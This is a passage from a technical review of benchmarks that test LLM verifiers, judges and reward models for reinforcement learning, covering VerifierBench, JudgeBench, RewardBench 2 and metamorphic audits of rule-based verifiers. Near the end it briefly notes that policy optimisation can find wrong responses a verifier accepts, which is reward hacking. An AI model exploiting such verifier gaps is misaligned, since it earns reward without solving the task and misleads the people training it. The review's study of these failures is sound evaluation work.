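Formulas are also a weak point on VerifierBench, and accuracy hides most of the problem. When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, its accuracy on formulas was 67.2%, but its F1 was only 11.0%. Together, these figures imply that it accepted only about seven correct formulas among 343 responses. CompassVerifier-32B accepted about 86 correct formulas, so there were at least that many, and GPT-4o rejected more than 90% of the correct ones.

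Accuracy can also be misleading on sequence answers. GPT-4o's accuracy is 86.8%, but so few of the responses are correct that rejecting them all would score between 85% and 90%. Its F1 is only 35.4%, compared with 74.6% for CompassVerifier-32B. The gap is wider on multi-part questions, where GPT-4o's F1 is 37.0% and CompassVerifier-32B's is 89.2%.

Multiple choice is the easy question type for trained verifiers. On VerifierBench, xVerify-0.5B-I reaches 95.7% accuracy on multiple-choice questions, well above GPT-4o's 80.0%, but its F1 on formulas is only 22.0%. Multiple choice also has a large influence on the overall scores, since the published figures imply that it accounts for about half of the correct responses in VerifierBench.

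On VerifyBench-Hard, 43% of the items are multiple choice. Weighting the four answer types equally would lower xVerify-0.5B-I's score from 78.1% to 73.1% and raise Math-Verify's from 76.0% to 78.5%, reversing their order. Math-Verify also has the highest score of any verifier on the hard set's numerical answers, at 84.5%, so the overall ranking would mislead someone who trains only on mathematics with numerical answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) concludes, however, that a strong model-based verifier becomes much more important for harder mathematical answers.

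### The effect of the prompt

A prompt can make a judge stricter or better at telling correct responses from wrong ones. Liu and colleagues tested two prompts on VerifyBench-Hard, and their results let us separate these effects. The same calculation from accuracy and F1 gives these estimates.

| Judge and prompt | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, prompt by Liu and colleagues | 51% | 6% | 0.46 |
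| DeepSeek-V3, VerifyBench prompt | 57% | 13% | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, prompt by Liu and colleagues | 60% | 14% | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, VerifyBench prompt | 63% | 36% | 0.27 |

DeepSeek-V3 tells correct responses from wrong ones about equally well with either prompt, but it is more lenient with the second. Its accuracy falls by three points because the added leniency causes more errors than it prevents on this set. The second prompt makes Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct worse at telling them apart, since the model accepts more than twice as many wrong responses but almost no additional correct ones.

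So a score reflects both the model and the prompt. A prompt that works better for one model may not work better for another, and ranking models with a single prompt can put some at a disadvantage. VerifyBench (Li) used xVerify's prompt for every verifier, but only the xVerify models had trained on it.

Scores can be quite consistent when the prompt stays the same. Two papers give xVerify-8B-I 83.1% and 83.2% on VerifyBench-Hard, and xVerify-0.5B-I 78.1% and 77.9%. Tencent's verifier is an exception: Yan and colleagues report 72.2%, and Liu and colleagues report 82.4%. The scores by answer type in Yan and colleagues' paper work out to 66.6% overall, so the paper's table row for this verifier probably contains a mistake.

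### Boxed answers and full responses

Li and colleagues gave verifiers either the full response or only the contents of the answer box, and limited their output to either 8 tokens or about 4,000. Their results tables give two percentages for each verifier, which are labeled accuracy and recall in the AAAI version. In the July 2025 preprint, the captions don't label the percentages, and the text uses the term "precision".

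The numbers support the AAAI version. For xVerify-8B-I in biology, the pair is 87.95% and 91.07%. If 249 biology responses were scored and 112 of them are correct, 219 right verdicts give an accuracy of exactly 87.95%. A recall of 91.07% means that the verifier accepted 102 correct responses, and no whole number of accepted responses would then give a precision of 87.95%. (The nearest is 102 out of 116, or 87.93%.)

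With short output, xVerify-9B-C's overall accuracy rose from 89.07% to 90.96% when it was given the full response instead of only the boxed answer. Its accuracy rose by two points in physics and less than one in biology, and fell by 0.2 points in chemistry. The overall figures imply that the largest gain was in mathematics, from about 79% to 83%. A boxed answer can omit information the verifier needs, such as what a variable stands for, and this probably matters more in mathematics than in chemistry.

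More context can lower a verifier's score. R1-Distill-Verifier-1.5B, a small trained verifier that reasons before judging, accepted 93.98% of correct responses when it saw only the boxed answer and 86.36% when it saw the full response. The responses are long, and a model this small may fail to identify which answer is final.

### Short and long verdicts

The evidence that longer output improves performance, especially for general models, is weaker than Li and colleagues suggest. xVerify only gives a short verdict, so raising the output limit above 8 tokens makes almost no difference, and its 8B model scores 90.03% with one limit and 90.06% with the other. The Qwen2.5 models also answer directly, and two of the three score lower with the higher limit. The Qwen3 models and those distilled from DeepSeek-R1 reason first, so they could not reach a verdict within 8 tokens, and the test only compares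 their performance with and without a verdict.

The higher limit may still have been too low for some of them. Qwen3-32B scores 84.69%, well below the 91.11% of the smaller Qwen3-14B. This may be because the larger model's reasoning ran past 4,000 tokens more often, but the paper doesn't report how many verdicts were cut off.

In Li and colleagues' table for full responses and long output, the general-purpose model Qwen3-14B has the highest overall accuracy, narrowly ahead of the trained verifier xVerify-9B-C at 90.86%. Qwen3-14B also leads in mathematics and physics, while xVerify models lead in chemistry and biology. These results conflict with the paper's conclusion that trained verifiers lead in accuracy in every setting.

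The other main conclusion, that trained verifiers are strict and general models are lenient, is better supported for xVerify than for trained verifiers as a group. The results are for mathematics with full responses and long output. The last column is an estimate based on the inferred number of correct responses.

| Verifier | Accuracy | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses misjudged |
|---|---|---|---|
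| xVerify-8B-I | 81.58% | 55.80% | about 4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.39% | 80.11% | about 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.37% | 78.73% | about 31% |
| *General-Reasoner* verifier | 68.77% | 88.12% | about 42% |

xVerify misses almost half of the correct answers in mathematics but rarely accepts a wrong one. The *General-Reasoner* verifier, which is also a trained model, errs in the opposite direction. Its makers' choice of training data probably matters more than whether a verifier is "trained" or "general".

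Some of the recall figures in these tables may be unreliable. The two tables swap the figures for xVerify-0.5B-I and xVerify-9B-C, so one of them must contain a copying error. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recall in mathematics falls from 91.99% with short output to 47.51% with long output, while accuracy barely changes. That is hard to believe because the model gives a direct verdict in both cases, especially since xVerify-8B-I's recall is identical in the two tables.

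### Saturation and newer models

VerifyBench (Yan) is close to saturated for strong general models. Eleven verifiers score between 92.85% and 95.85%, and with 2,000 items the sampling error on each score is about one point either way. Some of the remaining errors are probably labeling mistakes. The benchmark can still identify a weak verifier, such as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at 60.95%, but it can't reliably rank the best ones. VAR is also close to saturated, since even the smallest xVerify model exceeds 95% on both VAR test sets.

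Verifiers have little room left to improve on VerifyBench (Li) in chemistry and physics, where the best scores are around 96% to 97%. They have more room in mathematics, where the best score in the published tables is 85.39%. They can also improve on the two sets of disputed responses, but they can do so by learning a benchmark's conventions as well as by judging better.

The newest general models in the main tables of these four benchmarks are the gpt-oss models from August 2025, so the tables don't show how the strongest models of 2026 compare. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses VerifyBench-Hard, but only 316 of its 1,000 items. Scores on that sample aren't directly comparable with the ones above, because the mix of labels and answer types may differ.

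*VerifierBench* (2026), which is unrelated to the one by Liu and colleagues, includes 2026 models and tests whether a model can write a program that checks an AI agent's work. In one task, the agent had to change the location in a user's profile and leave the name and email alone. GPT-5.6-sol's program couldn't parse the profile and rejected all six correct cases. Claude Opus 4.8's program accepted all six, but it also accepted 12 of 18 wrong cases because it didn't properly check that the name and email were unchanged. Kimi K3's program checked both fields and accepted only two of the wrong cases.

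These results come from a single task and measure how well models write a checker, which is a different skill from judging an answer directly. They can't fill the gaps in the table of scores, but they show strong 2026 models producing both false negatives and false positives.

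## What do JudgeBench and RewardBench 2 measure without a reference answer?

JudgeBench measures whether a judge can tell a correct response from a wrong one when the same model wrote both. RewardBench 2 measures whether a reward model gives its highest score to the one good response among four. Neither benchmark supplies a reference answer, so the model being tested has to work out which response is right. JudgeBench uses only questions with an objectively correct answer, while RewardBench 2 also covers safety, relevance and other qualities. Only about a tenth of RewardBench 2's items are mathematics.

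### What the reference answer is worth

The verifiers in the previous section all had the reference answer. Yan and colleagues also tested twelve general LLM judges on VerifyBench without it, using the same responses and labels. The table shows seven of these judges, starting with the one whose score fell the most.

| Judge | Points lost | Accuracy without reference | Accuracy with reference |
|---|---|---|---|
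| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.0 | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.25 | 75.75% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.9 | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 16.06 | 73.95% | 90.01% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 13.65 | 80.15% | 93.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 8.25 | 75.0% | 83.25% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 5.6 | 55.35% | 60.95% |

Eleven of the twelve judges lost between 5.6 and 19 points without the reference answer. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored about 44%, which is below chance, with or without it. For Qwen3-32B, Youden's index fell from 0.92 to 0.58. Qwen3-1.7B with the reference was slightly more accurate than Qwen3-235B-A22B without it, although the larger model has well over a hundred times as many parameters.

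Without a reference answer, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct loses half as many points as Qwen3-32B, so the gap between them shrinks from 12.6 points to 3.9. Llama's weakness was in comparing answers, which probably matters much less when there is no reference.

Yan and colleagues then tested six reference-free reward models. They paired the two responses to each VerifyBench question and checked which scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. Four general reward models scored between 62.4% and 69.6%, and two domain-specific ones scored 75.9% and 78.0%. The model with the best score on RewardBench, an older set of general preference pairs, got 93.3% there but only 63.5% on VerifyBench.

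It would be a mistake to read 78.0% on pairs as nearly equal to Qwen3-32B's 78.9% without the reference, because ranking two responses is easier than labelling one. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong responses follow two bell curves of equal width, with their centres *d* standard deviations apart. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then

pair accuracy = Φ(d/√2)

best possible accuracy on single responses = Φ(d/2)

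Under these assumptions, a judge that ranks 78% of pairs correctly would be right on only about 71% of single responses, and a judge that is right on 78.9% of single responses would rank about 87% of pairs correctly.

### How JudgeBench makes its pairs

Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) designed *JudgeBench* to use pairs of responses that differ in correctness and little else. They took questions from datasets that provide answers and a program to check them, and sampled several responses to each question from GPT-4o. They discarded questions that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong, then paired a correct response with a wrong one for each remaining question.

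Of 1,400 questions from MMLU-Pro, a college-level multiple-choice test, only 347 had both a correct and an incorrect response, and the rest were discarded. The finished JudgeBench has 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on coding.

Drawing both responses from one model removes some shortcuts. A judge can't do well by recognising which response came from a stronger model, and a preference for its own model's writing can't affect its choice. Length doesn't help in JudgeBench either, since correct responses average 562 tokens and wrong ones 561.

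A pair would be mislabeled if the checking program rejected a correct response because of its format. Tan and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini grade every response as well, and removed any response on which the two disagreed.

A JudgeBench score depends partly on which model wrote the responses. The benchmark is especially hard for GPT-4o because it includes only questions that GPT-4o answers inconsistently. To measure this effect, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from responses by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Claude's accuracy as a judge was 64.3% on GPT-4o's pairs but 44.8% on its own. GPT-4o scored 56.6% on its own pairs and 53.9% on Claude's, which suggests that Claude's pairs are also harder in general.

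### Two orders and the chance level

Language models often prefer a response because of its position in the prompt. Nandakishore (2026), in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, showed judges the same responses in two orders, and Qwen3-8B changed its verdict on 22% of items. A reward model scores each response separately, so order has little effect, and the one in this study changed its choice on 0.2% of items.

JudgeBench runs each LLM judge twice on every pair of responses, swapping their order the second time, and counts contradictory verdicts as wrong. One correct verdict and one tie count as correct, while two ties count as wrong. JudgeBench gives 50% as the score for random guessing, but under these rules that score depends on how a judge guesses.

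| Way of guessing | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Always choose the response shown first | 0% |
| Toss a coin separately for each order | 25% |
| Choose arbitrarily, but stick to the choice in both orders | 50% |

A reward model that can't tell the better response from the worse one would score about 50%, because its scores are arbitrary but fixed. An LLM judge without that ability could score much lower. GPT-4o may well have some ability to tell the responses apart, then, even though it scores 50.9% with a basic prompt, which Tan and colleagues call no better than random guessing.

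The results for fine-tuned judges show how much consistency matters. Skywork's 8B judge scored 53.4%, but it gave contradictory verdicts on 66 of the 350 pairs. It was right on 187 of the other 284, or 66%. PandaLM, an older judge, scored 13.1%, mainly because 479 of its 700 verdicts were ties.

### JudgeBench scores at release and since

The table shows selected results. All the LLM judges except the first wrote their own answer to the question before comparing the responses.

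| Judge | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 44.2% | 48.0% | 66.1% | 61.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 54.1% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.3% | 66.3% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 64.3% |
| o1-preview | 66.2% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 85.7% | 75.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.1% | 82.7% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 73.1% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 67.5% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 100% | 80.9% |
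| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 59.7% | 66.3% | 83.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |

Tan and colleagues must have added DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini after the benchmark came out in October 2024, because both models date from January 2025. By then, reasoning models were scoring well above the others. When o3-mini went from low to high effort, its accuracy rose by 20 points on reasoning questions but by less than 5 on knowledge questions, where longer thinking can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

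The Skywork reward model matches Claude 3.5 Sonnet overall but scores at chance on coding, as do three of the other four reward models Tan and colleagues tested. The coding set has only 42 pairs, so each pair is worth 2.4 percentage points. The overall scores have a sampling error of two to three points.

In October 2026, Nandakishore published newer scores for three open models from 2025. An 8B reward model from Skywork's second series got 76.4%, Qwen3-32B got 61.5% and Qwen3-8B got 61.1%. These scores aren't directly comparable with the table above because the study tested on only 70% of the items. It also can't have counted contradictory verdicts as wrong, since its baseline, which always picks the first answer, scores 50%. The Qwen models were limited to 64 output tokens, too few to work through a hard question.

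These scores don't show how the strongest models of 2026 would do. But o3-mini already scored above 80% on JudgeBench in early 2025, so the 2026 models probably don't have much room to improve on that score, at least outside the knowledge questions.

### The six domains of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 items. About 70% of its prompts are previously unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. These questions came without reference answers, so the researchers needed other ways to establish which response was good.

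| Domain | Items | What makes a response good | How the researchers identified it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | No false claims | Two language models agreed |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as avoiding the letter u | Code, then a manual check |
| Mathematics | 183 | Correct solution | Majority vote, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Handles a harmful request properly | GPT-4o with written criteria, then a manual check |
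| Focus | 495 | Answers the question asked | The researchers had models write off-topic alternatives |
| Ties | 102 | Any of several correct answers | Written and checked by hand |

Mathematics is the only domain in RewardBench 2 that mainly tests reasoning. Its questions run from school geometry to college calculus, and some are easy. One asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°, and a wrong response claims that 80° is greater than 90°. Factuality mostly tests knowledge. Precise instruction following tests careful checking, which can be laborious but needs no reference answer. A reward model can get most of the focus items right by noticing that a response is off topic.

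The safety subset of RewardBench 2 depends on a policy about what models should do. The paper describes each safety item as having one response that refuses and three that comply, so a reward model that always favoured refusals could score very well.

In every RewardBench 2 domain except Ties, each item has one good response and three bad ones, and the reward model gets credit only if it scores the good one highest. Random guessing would get 25% of items right. If a model scored the good response above each bad one 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get 0.95³, or about 86%, of items right.

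Nandakishore measured both kinds of accuracy. The Skywork reward model got 95.0% of the pairs and 87.6% of the items right, close to this estimate. Qwen3-8B got 75.8% of the pairs right, which gives an estimate of 44% for the items, but it got 67.5% of them right. Its errors probably cluster on the same difficult questions, though choosing among four responses at once is also a different task from comparing two.

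### How ties work

"Name a color of the rainbow" has seven correct answers, and a good reward model should score them similarly. RewardBench 2 combines two tests for such questions. The model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the spread among the correct ones.

Suppose a model scores two correct answers, "red" and "green", at 4.0 and 3.8, and a wrong answer, "brown", at 2.0. The correct answers differ by 0.2, and the lower one is 1.8 above the wrong answer, so the model passes both tests. If it scores "green" at 2.2 instead, it still ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but it fails the other test because the correct answers now differ by 1.8 and the lower one is only 0.2 above the wrong answer.

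If those last three scores form a GRPO group, their average is 2.73, so "green" gets a negative advantage and training makes the policy less likely to give this correct answer.

A judge that only picks the best of four responses produces no scores to compare in this way. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), which tests such judges, drops the ties and keeps the other 1,763 items. Nandakishore also drops the ties. An overall score without ties is a different measure from the official score, which is the plain average of all six domains and so gives the 102 tie items as much weight as the 495 focus items.

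### Leading scores on RewardBench 2

These are five of the leading models in Malik and colleagues' table. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a reward model that outputs only a score, and the other four are language models used as judges.

| Model | Factuality | Instructions | Mathematics | Safety | Focus | Ties | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
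| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 | 77.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 76.5 |

The overall ranking is a poor guide to how well a model judges reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than the Skywork model in mathematics but ranks below it overall because it scores 18 points lower on focus. With 183 mathematics items, the sampling error on each mathematics score is about three points, so the 12-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

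The comparison slightly favors the language models because Malik and colleagues tried two prompts on each one and reported the result from whichever worked better. One prompt asked for the best of four responses, and the other asked for a rating of each response.

Models have improved quickly on the hardest parts. The researchers wrote in their introduction that leading models scored below 40% on precise instruction following and below 70% on mathematics, figures that their own table has since overtaken. (They also tested whether the scores predict results in actual use, with mixed findings for training.)

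In Nandakishore's more recent test, which leaves out ties, Skywork's 8B reward model scored 87.6%, Qwen3-32B 73.2% and Qwen3-8B 67.5%. Nandakishore chose the Skywork model because it was the best open reward model of its size on a snapshot of the leaderboard. Always choosing the longest response scored 22.3%, slightly below chance.

### Step-level benchmarks

Some benchmarks test whether a judge can find where the reasoning first goes wrong. The original is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), for which mathematics experts marked the earliest faulty step in each of 3,400 solutions or confirmed that there was none. The score is the harmonic mean of a judge's accuracy on faulty solutions and on sound ones. Among solutions with a correct final answer, a faulty step appeared in 3.5% of those for school word problems and 51.8% of those for olympiad problems from the Omni-MATH dataset.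 A verifier that compares only final answers should accept all of these flawed solutions. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses ProcessBench, but *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test, built from 200 responses by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 to recent olympiad-level problems. Most of the problems ask for a proof or another open-ended answer, and human experts graded all 1,860 steps, rejecting any that was poorly justified or depended on an earlier mistake. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a process reward model (one that scores each step), dropped from 78.3 on ProcessBench to 37.3 on the same task in Hard2Verify, where GPT-5 led with 69.7. The weaker judges failed mainly because they accepted nearly every step.

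### Solving and judging

Without a reference answer, the obvious way for a judge to check a response is to solve the question itself and compare the results, so mistakes in its own solution can lead it to misjudge the response.

Suppose a judge works this way and solves a share *s* of the questions. When it gets a question wrong, its answer agrees with a given wrong response with probability *m*. If it never errs in comparing answers, then

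correct responses accepted = s

wrong responses accepted = (1 − s) × m

If a judge solves 60% of the questions and *m* is 25%, it accepts 60% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones. Its accuracy on a balanced set is then 75%, close to what several judges in the VerifyBench test score without the reference. It rejects every correct response to a question it can't solve, and accepts wrong responses only when they share its mistake. Shared mistakes are probably most common when the judge and the policy are similar models.

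Tan and colleagues compared solving and judging directly by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves.

| Model | Solving, overall | Judging, overall | Solving, mathematics | Judging, mathematics | Solving, coding | Judging, coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 58.9% | 75.0% | 73.8% | 59.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% | 88.1% | 64.3% |
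| Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct | 57.7% | 56.9% | 67.9% | 69.6% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 37.5% | 64.3% | 64.3% | 26.2% |

(The paper seems to swap Llama's solving scores for reasoning and mathematics. The table above corrects this, because 67.9% matches a whole number of the 56 mathematics questions but not of the 98 reasoning questions.)

The overall figures are so close that Tan and colleagues call solving and judging highly correlated. Four models are weak evidence for that, and GPT-4o's solving score is near 50% partly because the researchers chose questions that it answers inconsistently. It's also surprising that judging isn't easier, since a judge has only two responses to choose from. If Claude picked the correct response whenever it could solve the question and otherwise guessed at random in each order of the responses, it would score about 73%, nine points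 above its actual score. Perhaps its mistaken answers often match the wrong response, or it abandons the right answer after reading a convincing wrong one.

A model's ability to judge answers can differ from its ability to solve problems. All four models are better at judging than solving in mathematics, but the reverse is true in coding. Some mathematical answers are easy to check without a full solution, for example by substituting a value back into an equation, and an algebra mistake may be visible in the working. In coding, a judge can't run the programs and has to find bugs by reading, while a model that writes its own program only needs one approach that works.

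Pandit and colleagues are more optimistic about judging. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own proofs, and the share of steps each model judged correctly was usually higher than the share it had written correctly. But a judge that accepts every step would get the same share right as the writer. Balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong steps, is better evidence because accepting everything would score only 50%. GPT-5 reached 86.5% across the responses of all three models. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 70.6%, although it wrote a fully correct solution in only 4 of its 72 attempts.

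## Which verifier errors do fixed benchmarks miss?

The benchmarks above test verifiers on responses that models have already written. If those responses rarely contain a particular form of answer, a verifier can mishandle that form and still score well. The benchmark responses also stay the same, while a policy's responses change as it trains. Researchers can look for untested answer forms by rewriting reference answers, and can check a verifier's verdicts on the policy's own responses.

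### Metamorphic testing

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody knows the right output in advance. The tester changes an input in a way that should affect the output predictably, then checks whether it does. For example, a search engine shouldn't find more results after the user adds a restriction.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tests verifiers with a method researchers normally use to test models. A program rewrites a reference answer without changing its mathematical value, for example from 1/2 to 0.5, and the verifier compares the new version with the original. The two are equal by construction, so any rejection is a false negative, and nobody has to label the answers. Other rewrites deliberately change the value, so any acceptance is a false positive.

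Rewriting answers with fixed rules avoids the mistakes that GPT-4o may have made when it rewrote answers for VAR. But this method still treats every mathematically equal answer as correct. Math-Verify's default configuration accepts every unreduced fraction in the test, such as 12/36 for 1/3, and is scored as right each time, even though some questions ask for lowest terms.

Xin used 4,990 reference answers. Of these, 2,990 come from existing mathematics datasets and the other 2,000 are synthetic. The synthetic ones were necessary because sets and intervals make up only 0.1% of the answers in the datasets, so a random sample of 2,000 would contain about two. The audit applied 43 rewriting rules, in 14 groups, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers:

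- Math-Verify with its default settings, which extract LaTeX.
- Math-Verify with settings that extract only plain expressions.
- A string normaliser from the DeepSeekMath line of software, which tidies up two strings and compares them.
- A three-step cascade, which compares the answers as strings, then as numbers, then with symbolic algebra.

### How many rewrites each verifier accepts

Each verifier's published acceptance rate covers only the groups of rewrites that the verifier is supposed to handle. For example, rejecting sets doesn't lower the string normaliser's rate. Xin decided which groups each verifier is supposed to handle and published the list so that others can dispute it.

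| Verifier | Rewrites counted | Accepted | Accepted out of all 31,266 |
|---|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 28,570 | 95.2% | about 87% |
| Three-step cascade | 31,266 | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default | 31,266 | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 22,953 | 53.8% | about 42% |

Gupta and Joshi cite the range from 53.8% to 95.2%. The second column shows that the verifiers' scores cover different rewrites, although Xin describes the range as a comparison on identical inputs. The last column adds the omitted groups back in, using the paper's rejection rates for them. On the same rewrites, the string normaliser does not outscore the cascade.

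Removing the synthetic answers also reverses the top two places, although Xin describes the order as unchanged. The cascade then accepts 88.3% and the string normaliser 87.8%. Math-Verify's two configurations stay at the bottom and disagree with each other on 49.9% of all the rewrites.

### The answer forms that fail most

Both configurations of Math-Verify reject the LaTeX code for 1/2 if a full stop or a line break follows it. Changes to whitespace and punctuation cause 93.0% of the default configuration's failures and 74.1% of the plain one's. Xin concludes that the main problem is text cleanup, which is easy to fix, rather than parsing difficult mathematics.

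But those percentages depend heavily on the test's mix of rewrites, because half of them change only whitespace or punctuation. Rejection rates for each group of rewrites are a fairer comparison. An asterisk marks a group outside the verifier's stated scope.

| Type of rewrite | Number | Math-Verify, default | Math-Verify, plain | String normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitespace or punctuation | 15,704 | 37.2% | 50.0% | 4.4% |
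| Fractions and decimals | 1,725 | about 0% | 19.1% | 25.4% |
| Sets | 634 | 37.5% | 97.5%* | 100%* |
| Square roots | 404 | 0.2% | 31.4%* | 35.1% |

Math-Verify's default configuration is as likely to reject a rewritten set as an answer with a stray full stop. Sets account for only 3.8% of its failures because the test contains so few of them. They would probably be a bigger problem than stray full stops for someone training on questions about sets and solution ranges.

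The audit doesn't measure how often models write each form. When a response ends with a boxed answer, the full stop usually comes after the box, so the full-stop error may be less common in training than in the audit. The box itself can have a larger effect. The default configuration accepted 75.1% of boxed answers, the plain one 8.0% and the string normaliser none. Xin counts these as differences in design, since a string normaliser is meant to run after other code has removed the box. But if a developer forgot that step, the normaliser would reject every correct boxed answer.

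Xin also suggests that the audit gives a lower bound on the false-negative rate for real responses, which the paper puts near 38%. This doesn't follow. The 38% seems to come from the audit by Xu and colleagues, where it was the share of *rejected* responses that were correct. Xin credits the figure to *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025), whose own check found 52 false negatives among 500 responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In one, a rule-based verifier rejected 0.028672 because the reference answer was written as 448/15625, though the two are exactly equal.

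### Rejections and crashes

A verifier can also fail to return a verdict because it can't parse an answer, crashes or runs out of time. Xin records these failures separately and limits each comparison to five seconds.

Both Math-Verify configurations and the string normaliser always returned a verdict, so all their failures were wrongful rejections. The cascade returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites and accepted all of those. It failed to parse the other 3,967, including every set and every unreduced fraction.

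Distinguishing crashes from rejections matters most for wrong answers. If a tester counted crashes as rejections, a verifier that crashed on everything would have a false-positive rate of zero. In training, a crash that earns a reward of 0 has the same effect on the policy as a rejection. But the developer can detect a crash and send the response to another verifier, whereas they can't tell from the output whether a rejection is wrong.

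### A tolerance that fails at 10,000

The cascade's second step accepts two numbers if they differ by no more than one part in 10,000. Xin gives the tolerance without the full inequality, but if the cascade scales it by the reference, the rule is

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

The permitted error therefore grows with the reference. The table shows what happens to an answer that is one too high.

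| Reference | Largest permitted error | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 71 | 0.0071 | 72 | Rejected |
| 9,000 | 0.9 | 9,001 | Rejected |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,001 | Accepted |
| 250,000 | 25 | 250,001 | Accepted |

For a reference answer of 250,000, the rule accepts 25 wrong whole numbers on each side. In the audit, the cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted all 206 when it was 10,000 or more. The other three verifiers rejected every off-by-one answer.

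The cascade accepted 16.0% of these wrong answers overall, but that average is of little use for choosing training data because the error depends on the size of the answer. It would never occur on AIME questions, whose answers run from 0 to 999, but it would occur on counting problems with large answers whenever a response was off by one. A fixed benchmark could easily miss this error, because detecting it requires wrong responses within 0.01% of a large reference answer. A test for false negatives alone would also miss it, since the cascade accepted every equal answer that it could parse.

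The same tolerance is rather strict for small numbers. It rejects 0.333 for 1/3 because the error, about 0.00033, is ten times what the rule permits. Requiring exact equality between whole numbers would remove the off-by-one error but would also reject sensibly rounded large answers. Xin doesn't name a package that uses the cascade, so it's unclear how many training runs use this rule.

### Responses that change during training

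Metamorphic testing covers answer forms that a benchmark lacks, but it doesn't test a verifier on the responses it will judge in training. Gupta and Joshi note that almost all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs. In one study they cite, a verifier without reference answers rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weaker model but only 17% from a stronger one. It also rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. As a policy learns to solve harder problems, more of its correct responses are to problems on which such a verifier does badly.

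Rule-based verifiers have lower recall on responses from stronger models, which Huang and colleagues attribute to complex questions that only those models can solve. The responses in VerifyBench (Yan) come from models from early 2025 or earlier, so a verifier's score there may not hold for a newer policy model.

Optimisation can also find wrong responses that a verifier accepts, and Yan and colleagues say that their benchmark cannot detect this.

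### Checking verdicts with another model

The obvious remedy is to judge a sample of the policy's responses again, with a more reliable judge. Huang and colleagues did this at each checkpoint, a saved copy of the policy during training. The policy answered 1,000 training questions, GPT-4o judged the responses, and the researchers compared the average of its verdicts with the average reward from the verifier. If GPT-4o is always right, the difference is

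average reward − share of correct responses = share of false positives − share of false negatives

Both shares on the right are percentages of all responses. A growing positive difference is a clear warning, but a difference of zero doesn't mean the verifier is accurate. If 5% of responses are false positives and another 5% are false negatives, the two averages are equal even though 10% of the verdicts are wrong. Comparing individual verdicts avoids this problem.

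Xu and colleagues compared individual verdicts on the responses from their training runs. By the end, the rules had rejected at least one correct response to 46.7% of the questions given to Qwen2.5-7B and 50.5% of those given to Qwen2.5-Math-7B. These shares are cumulative, so they could only rise as the policy wrote more responses. It wrote eight to each question in each of 12 passes through the data, or 96 per question. The researchers suggest that the shares rose because the policy was trying more varied answer formats, which may also have contributed.

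### A human audit of 177 verdicts

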